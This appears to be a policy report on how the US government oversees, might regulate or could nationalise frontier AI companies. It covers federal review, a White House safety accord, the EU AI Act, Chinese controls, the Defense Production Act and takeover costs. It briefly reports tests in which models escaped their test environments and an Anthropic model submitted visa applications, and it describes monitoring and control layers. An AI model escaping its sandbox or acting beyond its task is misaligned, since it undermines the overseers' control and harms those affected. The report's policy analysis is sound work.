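By October the Commerce Department's review had become normal practice for the leading companies. It had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, most recently, Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

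Developers have several reasons to take part. The hacking test is secret, so a company cannot work out for itself whether a model is above the threshold. As heise points out, a developer that guessed wrong could break its voluntary commitment by accident, so it is safer to ask. The government is also a large customer, and the events of February and June showed that it has other ways to act against a company that displeases it.

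The order gives officials access to a model for review and a role in choosing its first users, but the company does not need their approval to release it. A developer that skipped the review would break no federal law, and if officials retaliated, it could sue, as Anthropic did in the spring. The threat of a lawsuit offers limited protection, though, because a model may be out of date by the time a court rules.

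Federal review before release is therefore a practice, not a legal duty. The order's promise about licensing covers only what "this section" authorises, so it does not stop the government from using other laws to restrict a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Once a developer has published the required reports, it can release its model without anyone's consent.

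### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order changes nothing for companies yet, but it could matter later. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and the definition in a law usually determines whom the law covers. The term is also confusing, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI that far surpasses people, while the order applies it to existing AI.

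The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which build models and rent out much of the computing power that others use, did not sign.

Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives reports from all three and makes sure the company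 acts on them.

The accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which models got out of the test environment.

None of the four layers involves reporting to the government. They give a company's directors more information, and the directors decide what to do with it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal requirements, although it says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

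The signatories and officials disagree about what should come next. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", which Basu takes as a sign that Sacks considers the job done. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

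### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump named four officials to lead a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

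The task force began by warning AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. It was responding to a test in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the warning as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

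It is unclear what governments would do to an AI company that ignored them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at a meeting where no new laws or rules were discussed. Michael is to build a system through which companies can give early warning of security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. The accord sets no penalty for an AI company that fails to report these problems, whereas a bank that fails to report a suspicious transaction can face a heavy fine.

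Some of the task force's leaders have legal powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from a company and act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about safety. The Pentagon can choose not to buy a company's products. A company may therefore take a warning from these officials seriously even if the task force itself cannot punish anyone.

The accord had no deadlines, so the task force and the six companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee.

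The companies are still free to ignore these dates. The auditors have no deadline, and each company hires its own. An auditor who starts in December may have no standards to check the company against until the end of January, and the company will write those standards itself.

Curi reports that Kupor and other officials expect securities law to give audits more force than this suggests. If an auditor warns a company's directors about a danger and they hide it from investors, shareholders can sue and regulators can investigate. The officials think this legal threat could rival traditional government oversight.

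That seems too optimistic. Securities law protects investors from being misled, and a company can often satisfy it by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to argue that they were misled, and people who own no shares get no protection. The threat is also weaker at OpenAI, which has delayed its stock-market listing and so has fewer duties to disclose.

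The task force's main job is to recommend, within 120 days of adopting its charter (by about 12 February 2027), what the government should do. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use work, and risks from models that people fail to control.

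The administration is divided over what to do. Curi describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as working behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor argues that AI changes so quickly that fixed rules could soon be obsolete and do unintended harm. That is a reasonable objection to fixed technical thresholds, such as a set amount of computing. But a law could give an agency the power to inspect models and update the tests, much as American law lets officials add pathogens to the select agent list.

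### What Congress could change

Several bills would turn parts of this voluntary arrangement into law. They would give the government quite different powers.

| Bill | What the government could do | What it could not do under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers submit models for testing and hand over code, data and weights | Block a model because it did badly in the tests |
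| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a top AI company to shut down or slow a model | Choose who uses a model that it leaves running |
| Remote Access Security Act | Restrict foreigners' remote use of controlled chips | Restrict Americans' use of the same chips |

Of these bills, the first would do most to inform the government and the second would do most to let it act. They would work better together, since officials who could shut down a model but not test it might have to rely on the company's own account of the danger. A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit the most advanced systems. Both a ban and a licensing system let the state stop a project, but a ban applies to every company, while licensing lets officials decide company by company.

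None of the bills in the table would establish full licensing, because developers could release a model unless the government acted to stop it.

The bills will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November, but they will have to restart the committee process. Trump will remain president until January 2029. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him, which would be very difficult to get for a new regulatory system.

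### Telling the government first

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

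The government acted on the warning before the public knew about it. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, and US officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The government got this information without owning any part of either company and without a general licensing law. The companies themselves decided to inform officials and to keep the details secret. After the Second World War, by contrast, American law restricted information about the design of atomic weapons from the moment anyone produced it.

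They had good reasons to do so, since publishing an attack on widely used encryption would endanger their own customers and invite a harsh government response. Their interests might not align as well with the government's in other cases. A company might hesitate to report a discovery that showed its own model was unsafe, or one that it expected an intelligence agency to exploit instead of fix.

### Legal duties in the European Union

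The European Union relies much more on binding law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The duties apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The act let the Commission begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

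Even so, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. The Commission can order a model off the European market, a power no American agency clearly has over the American market. But the Commission cannot make a company in California stop training a model or withdraw it in the United States. A developer that finds the rules too burdensome can keep its model out of Europe.

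### How China steers private companies

Private companies also build most of China's leading models, but the Chinese state has more ways to direct them. Under rules from 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening it to the Chinese public. A technical standard from 2024 requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

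This comes much closer to licensing than anything in American law, but it mainly controls what the public can read. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to people in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights for foreigners to download without going through the same process.

The Chinese state also exerts control through small shareholdings. ByteDance, which created TikTok, also develops AI models. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Many private companies have Communist Party committees too. In 2025, according to the Financial Times, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, which pushed them towards Chinese suppliers.

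When the Pentagon put its label on Anthropic, the company criticised the decision in public and persuaded a judge to block part of it. A Chinese AI company could hardly expect to do the same, because it would have few independent institutions to turn to. An informal request from a Chinese official can therefore work much like an order, and the state can steer these companies closely while nearly all of their shares remain privately owned.

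### Who controls American frontier AI?

In the United States, the answers to the five control questions depend on whether we look at the law or at what happened in 2026.

| Question | Under federal law | In practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Private shareholders | Private shareholders |
| Who may use it? | Whomever the company accepts, subject to sanctions and export controls | The company, except when the Commerce Department shut out foreigners in June |
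| Who inspects it? | No agency has a general duty to inspect models | The Commerce Department, by agreement; companies have also promised to hire auditors |
| Who can stop it? | The company; no agency has clear power to withdraw an unsafe model | The company, although one export order led to the shutdown of two models |
| Who decides what it is used for? | The company and its customers, within the criminal law | The same, although the Pentagon tried to override Anthropic's limits |

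The weak version of the claim requires the state to have power over both who uses a technology and whether it continues. The June shutdown is the best evidence that American frontier AI meets this test. But the Commerce Department relied on a power over foreign access, and the shutdown followed because Anthropic could not readily tell foreign users from Americans. If a company could check every user's nationality, the same order would leave the model running for Americans, and the government would have power over who used it but not over whether it continued.

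Frontier AI therefore only partly meets the test. The CDC can suspend a laboratory's work on anthrax, whoever the scientists are, under a law Congress wrote for that purpose. No federal official has an equivalent power over an AI model that is dangerous in American hands. Anthropic itself decided to stop releasing new frontier models in November, and it can start again without asking anyone.

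## Could a government take over an AI company, and what would it gain?

An American president can already order an AI company to put military work ahead of work for other customers, and may be able to dictate some of the terms. Taking the company over would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost more than a year of US defence spending. Their staff could then leave, taking with them much of what makes the companies valuable.

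### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. The Trump administration apparently dropped its threat to use the act against Anthropic in favour of the supply-chain label, according to Lawfare. As a result, no court has decided how far the act reaches into an AI company.

The least controversial power in the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to give defence contracts priority over its other contracts. If this were applied to an AI company, the Pentagon would get the same product as other customers, but sooner. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government uses this power regularly, including for software.

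The act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has seldom used it since.

Rozenshtein distinguishes two things the Pentagon might have demanded. The milder one is Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government could argue that this is an existing product because the model's weights would not change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms, unless the department directs otherwise.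 Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude. Deleting a contract clause would not change Claude's training, which might still lead it to refuse some military requests. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government order a company to make one. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws, and it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, though the law on this is unsettled.

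An expert told Courthouse News that no government had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. Because refusing such an order can be a crime, a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days.

None of these powers lets the government take a company. The 1950 act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

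The rest of the act is temporary too. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in the autumn of 2025. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), but by mid-September the date had moved to December (Phillips, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, 2026). A House bill would extend the act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). Trump says that this act and other existing laws already let the government deal with AI threats, although experts told Phillips that nobody has tested them on frontier models.

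### Why a president would need Congress

The main legal obstacle to a takeover by presidential order is the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Truman had seized the steel mills, arguing that a steel shortage would endanger troops in Korea. The Court ruled six to three that a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to seize private property, and that Truman had none.

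Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to end strikes, so Truman's power was at its weakest. A president who seized OpenAI would face a similar argument, because Congress chose not to renew the requisition power.

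Declaring an emergency would not help a president much in taking over an AI company. A declaration only lets him use powers that Congress has already written into other laws. The best known of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, concerns foreign threats. It lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but he can confiscate property only from foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack against the United States. A president might invoke the act because an AI company has foreign investors, but freezing their shares would not give him control of the company.

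At least one old seizure law, the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces, as long as the government pays fair compensation. The law covers "articles or materials", and an AI company would argue that access to a model is neither.

Congress could remove these obstacles by passing a law, and it can move quickly when frightened. It made airport screening a federal responsibility about ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The need for legislation would therefore protect AI companies much better from a president acting alone than from a frightened Congress.

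### What the government would have to pay

Congress would have to pay for any company it took. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which courts usually interpret as the fair market value on the day of the taking. The rule applies to intangible property as well as to buildings. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, whose customers had to go elsewhere. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for the loss of those customers as well as for the use of the building and machines. An AI company would have a much larger claim of this kind, because most of its value lies in its models, customers and prospects.

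The table compares some 2026 valuations with the annual defence law for that fiscal year, which Manufacturing Dive put at $901 billion. The OpenAI figure is from a March funding round, as reported in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). The Anthropic figure is from Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), and the last is from a press release by Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

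| What the government would take | Value | Years of defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February) | $380 billion | 0.4 |
| OpenAI (March) | $852 billion | 0.9 |
| Both companies | $1.23 trillion | 1.4 |
| Half of the largest American AI companies (June) | $7 trillion | 7.8 |

The Anthropic figure is especially out of date. The company's shares have traded on a stock exchange since November, so the government would have to pay their market value on the day of the takeover. A friendly purchase could cost more than a compulsory one, because buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium. At a 30% premium over its March valuation, OpenAI would cost about $1.1 trillion.

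Google's AI business has no market price of its own because Google's parent company owns it. Similarly, buying xAI would mean buying SpaceX or breaking it up.

The comparison with defence spending makes a purchase look less affordable than it is, because most of a defence budget is spent within a few years, while the government could later sell the company. If the Treasury borrowed $1.23 trillion at 4%, the interest would be about $49 billion a year. The larger risk is that the company would lose its value under government ownership.

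A government might be tempted to threaten a company first and buy it once the share price had fallen. When setting compensation for a compulsory purchase, courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking. But it would be hard to prove how much of a fall in an AI company's shares came from official threats rather than a general loss of confidence in AI.

### What part ownership would give the government

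In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had been due to receive as grants. The government became one of Intel's largest shareholders but gained little formal say, because it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel, by contrast, it has a golden share that lets it veto decisions such as closing plants but gives it no claim on the profits.

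Trump did not make clear which kind of arrangement he wanted when he spoke about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 5 June 2026. He said the shares "could be given to the American public", and five days later he promised to meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss it, according to press reports quoted by Techdirt. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance also said Trump supported giving the public a stake.

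Sam Altman first suggested the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", to which it would donate shares. The 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered was worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation. Tech Times reported that Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government shares. However, a Senate summary of Sanders's bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes an earlier Anthropic proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI".

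Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that Trump is in effect demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. OpenAI's early interest suggests it saw some advantage in the plan too. A government that owns part of OpenAI has a financial reason to avoid regulating it too harshly or helping its smaller rivals. According to Tech Times, this is critics' main objection.

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he published on 18 June, leaves much less to the companies. It would apply to businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%, and each share would be worth roughly half as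 much because the company would receive no money for the new shares.

The new shares would match the old ones class by class, so a founder whose shares carry ten votes each could not outvote the government. A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and appoint as many directors as its half share allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own.

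The promised income is less certain. Sanders's office says the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, far more than these companies are likely to pay in dividends. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, which protects its votes but leaves it unclear where the rest of the money would come from. According to the press release, the companies, not the government, would also bear the losses if share prices fell. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would lose as much as any other investor with a half stake.

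Sanders calls the measure a tax, which would matter in court because the government does not have to compensate people for ordinary taxes. Shareholders would argue that a demand for half of a company, payable only in voting shares, is a taking. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) questioned whether the bill could survive a constitutional challenge and noted that it would reach companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Large companies would first have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, with only 90 days to do so under the Senate summary.

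| Stake | Votes | Board seats | Income | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% | Mostly committed to the board's side | None | Any rise in the shares, and dividends if Intel pays them | Agreed in 2025 |
| Trump's proposed AI stakes | Not specified | Not specified | For the public, in some form | No deal announced |
| OpenAI's fund, reportedly 5% | Not specified | Not specified | For the public | A proposal |
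| Sanders's bill, 50% | Half | In proportion to its votes | 5% of the fund's value a year | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Altman told Sanders that the public should have a share in AI companies but that he could not support a 50% share (Fortune, 2026). Some members of Congress instead want to restrict government shareholdings, and a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would limit equity investments (Gillman, 2026).

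### Where "potential nationalization" comes from

The phrase "potential nationalization" comes from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which uses it once, in the last of the testing programme's eight duties. According to the text on the U.S. Congress website, the programme would have to draw up options of this kind "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise".

The bill would have required officials to write proposals, not to take over a company. The energy secretary would have sent Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and updated it every year. The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. To nationalise anything, Congress would still have had to pass another law and pay the owners.

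Models would not have to pass the bill's tests, so Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, overstated its text when he called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (quoted in Reason, 2025). But a hostile secretary could delay a release by repeatedly asking the developer for more information.

### What would a takeover capture?

A government that took over an AI company would get its offices, computers, contracts and model weights. It could run the existing models immediately if enough engineers stayed, but it might not be able to build better ones.

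In the Substack essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues that taking over a lab by force would destroy much of what the government wanted. Building a frontier model depends on the judgement of a fairly small number of researchers, who often cannot write down why one training run works and another fails. They can easily leave, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many are already rich enough to turn down a large salary, and some chose their employer because of its position on safety.

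The essay describes a hypothetical dispute in which the Pentagon forces Anthropic to train away Claude's refusals. Anthropic delivers the new model, but staff stop working late and the job takes twice as long as usual. A few senior safety researchers resign, and their colleagues lose months to reorganisation. Investors worry that the government will requisition the company's technology, so it struggles to raise money for the computers it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and brings in security clearances and paperwork that slow it further. Customers drift to competitors, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

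The story is a thought experiment, as jhallard acknowledges, and each step makes the next one look more certain than it is. The essay's best real example is Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals at enormous salaries and still had not caught up with the top companies when jhallard was writing. This shows that a company cannot easily build a good team by hiring individuals. But a takeover would start with a team that already worked well together, so the example is weaker evidence about whether that team would stay together.

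Wartime history fits the argument less well. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project in large numbers and put up with secrecy and military rules, largely because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. AI researchers might similarly stay if the takeover followed an attack or the outbreak of a major war, but they would be much more likely to leave if it followed a quarrel over contract terms. The reason for a takeover could therefore affect its success as much as the legal method does.

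The researchers would also need somewhere to go. In the imagined takeover, they could join a competitor because the government takes over only one company. If the government took over all of the leading American companies, or controlled the supply of advanced chips, a researcher who resigned could found a company but might not be able to train a frontier model. Some could move abroad, and others might retire.

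Automation is the weakness that jhallard takes most seriously. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives and many AI agents would be more like a defence contractor. A government that waited might eventually be able to take over such a company without ruining it. Nobody knows whether AI will replace the most valuable researchers or make their judgement even more valuable.

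How much the government loses when staff leave also depends on its goal. If it wants the best model every year, their departure could defeat the purpose of the takeover. If it wants to stop a dangerous project, it does not need anyone to build the next model. It would not need to own the company either, since a law letting officials shut a model down would achieve the same thing for far less than a trillion dollars.

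### Would one government project be safer?

Some supporters of a takeover want the government to go further and merge frontier AI development into a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines how such a project could reduce its risks, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks.)

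A single project might not require strict nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much of the country's computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies. It is doubtful that courts or Congress would allow this, for the same reasons that forced retraining is doubtful.

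The best argument for a single project is that it could end the race between American companies. A company that pauses to investigate a danger may lose customers to a rival that does not, while a project with no domestic rival could spend longer investigating. Part ownership would not necessarily end the race. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies, so the commission could not arrange for OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together.

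A single project would still have foreign rivals, and its founders might create it to beat them. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to racing to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects an American project to try to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and recommends that its leaders stay willing to give up that goal if they find they cannot reach it safely. Giving it up would be very difficult for officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on winning.

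Supporters also expect better security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that companies might need state help to stop determined governments from stealing model weights. A single project would have fewer sites to guard and could require security clearances. But a private company can also accept help from intelligence agencies, and a thief who got into the only project would find all of the country's best work there.

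The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and accept the consequences. In a government project, the people who wanted to use a model for surveillance and the people who decided whether to allow it could answer to the same president. Employees could object or resign, but the public might never hear about it if the work was classified. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal "power grab" among the emergencies the project should prepare for.

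A government project would also need its own safety checks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model. Before each stage, the developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff with safety concerns could raise them through a confidential process that would have to resolve the dispute.

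Urgent warnings would need to reach senior decision-makers quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for this is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for the most serious threats. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These are sensible precautions, but most could apply to private companies too, so they are not in themselves a reason to centralise. Some would be harder to enforce inside the government, because officials can be slow to act against their own side, as they were at some state laboratories. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need to be as independent of the project as the CDC was of the Army at Fort Detrick. Its members would also have to be willing to halt a project the president might regard as essential to national survival.

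## Which precedent does frontier AI resemble?

Frontier AI resembles banking because it is privately funded, and atomic weapons because of what armed forces might do with it, but none of the precedents matches it closely. People who forecast how governments will treat AI companies disagree partly because they give these resemblances different weight.

### Five cases compared

| | BSL-4 laboratories | Smallpox stocks | Atomic weapons | Banking | Frontier AI |
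|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private market | Very small | None | No lawful one | Huge | Huge |
| Number of sites | Dozens | Two | Nine countries have them | Thousands of banks in the US alone | A handful of leading companies, though anyone can run an open-weight model |
| Ease of copying | A thief with skill and equipment could grow more from one vial | Hard, but DNA synthesis is making it easier | Very hard without enriched uranium or plutonium | A customer whom one bank refuses can try another | Hard to train a model, easy to copy its weights |
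| Who pays | Mostly governments | Governments | Governments | Customers | Investors and customers |
| Military value | Mostly defensive | Outlawed as a weapon | Decisive | Indirect, through sanctions | Useful for hacking now, perhaps decisive later |
| Could the state run it? | It runs most of them | It does | It does, with contractors | Yes, as some countries do | It could run existing models but might struggle to build better ones |

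The size of a technology's private market is the best guide to who will own it, and best explains why Congress let companies own nuclear reactors but not nuclear weapons. Frontier AI has plenty of buyers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. On market size alone, we would expect AI companies to stay private. Market size is a weaker guide to control. Governments regulate banks heavily despite their large market, although a rich industry can lobby against the rules.

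Ownership and control are both easier when there are few sites. An agency could put an inspector in every company that trains frontier models, but not with everyone who runs an open-weight model, because nobody knows who they all are.

If a technology is easy to copy, a government gains little by owning the original. A government that bought OpenAI would have its models' weights, but would still have to keep everyone else from getting a copy or training something similar. It would then also have to control things that are harder to copy, such as advanced chips.

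Whoever pays for a technology often ends up owning it, as governments did with the atomic bomb and most BSL-4 laboratories. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.3% of $65 billion. The government therefore cannot steer the company by withholding money, as it can with a laboratory that depends on grants. That would change if investors lost confidence and the company needed the government to rescue it.

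States tend to control technologies with military value, but they less often own the companies that make them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners freely. Boeing remains a private company while making both. Military and civilian products are harder to separate with AI, because a model that can find security holes in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's.

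Finally, a state is more likely to own a technology it can run. Researchers might leave an AI company if the state took it over, which makes owning one less attractive. That risk matters less for control, since an agency needs far fewer experts to test a model than to build one.

Four precedents are too few to show how much weight each feature deserves. People can therefore cite a precedent for expecting a state takeover if they stress military value, or against expecting one if they stress revenue.

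### Where the comparisons fail

The Select Agent Program relies heavily on rules about storage and transfer, which would protect a model less well than they protect anthrax. A laboratory can count its vials, and a missing one is evidence of theft. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. A pathogen can also multiply, but growing it takes skill and a suitable laboratory, which copying a file does not require.

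Pathogens also stay on the list for decades, while AI models soon lose their place at the frontier. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that any expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year or so. A government that listed dangerous models by name would have to keep adding new ones, including models from small developers. Ball would rather regulate frontier companies, including how they do research and what models they use internally.

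Banks look for a crime that the law has already defined, and they can learn from decades of convictions, whereas an AI company has to watch for harms that may never have happened before, from a model whose abilities it does not fully know. A bank that misses one launderer in ten still gives the police useful evidence about the other nine. If an AI company catches nine people making a pandemic virus but misses a tenth, that person could still cause a pandemic. A screening system that misses as much as banking's does might be worth having for AI fraud, but nobody should rely on it to prevent a catastrophe.

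The comparison with the bomb fails because AI has so many peaceful uses. According to The Cairo Review, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says he recommends his chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang has a financial interest in chip sales, but he is right that a bomb has no equivalent of medical imaging or logistics. But governments can track advanced chips, as they can enriched uranium. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. However, a country needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than to train one, so chip controls come too late once the model's weights are public.

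### How far behind are open-weight models?

Controls on the leading companies can keep a capability from the public only until an open-weight model has it too. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long such controls can delay public access.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared overall benchmark scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

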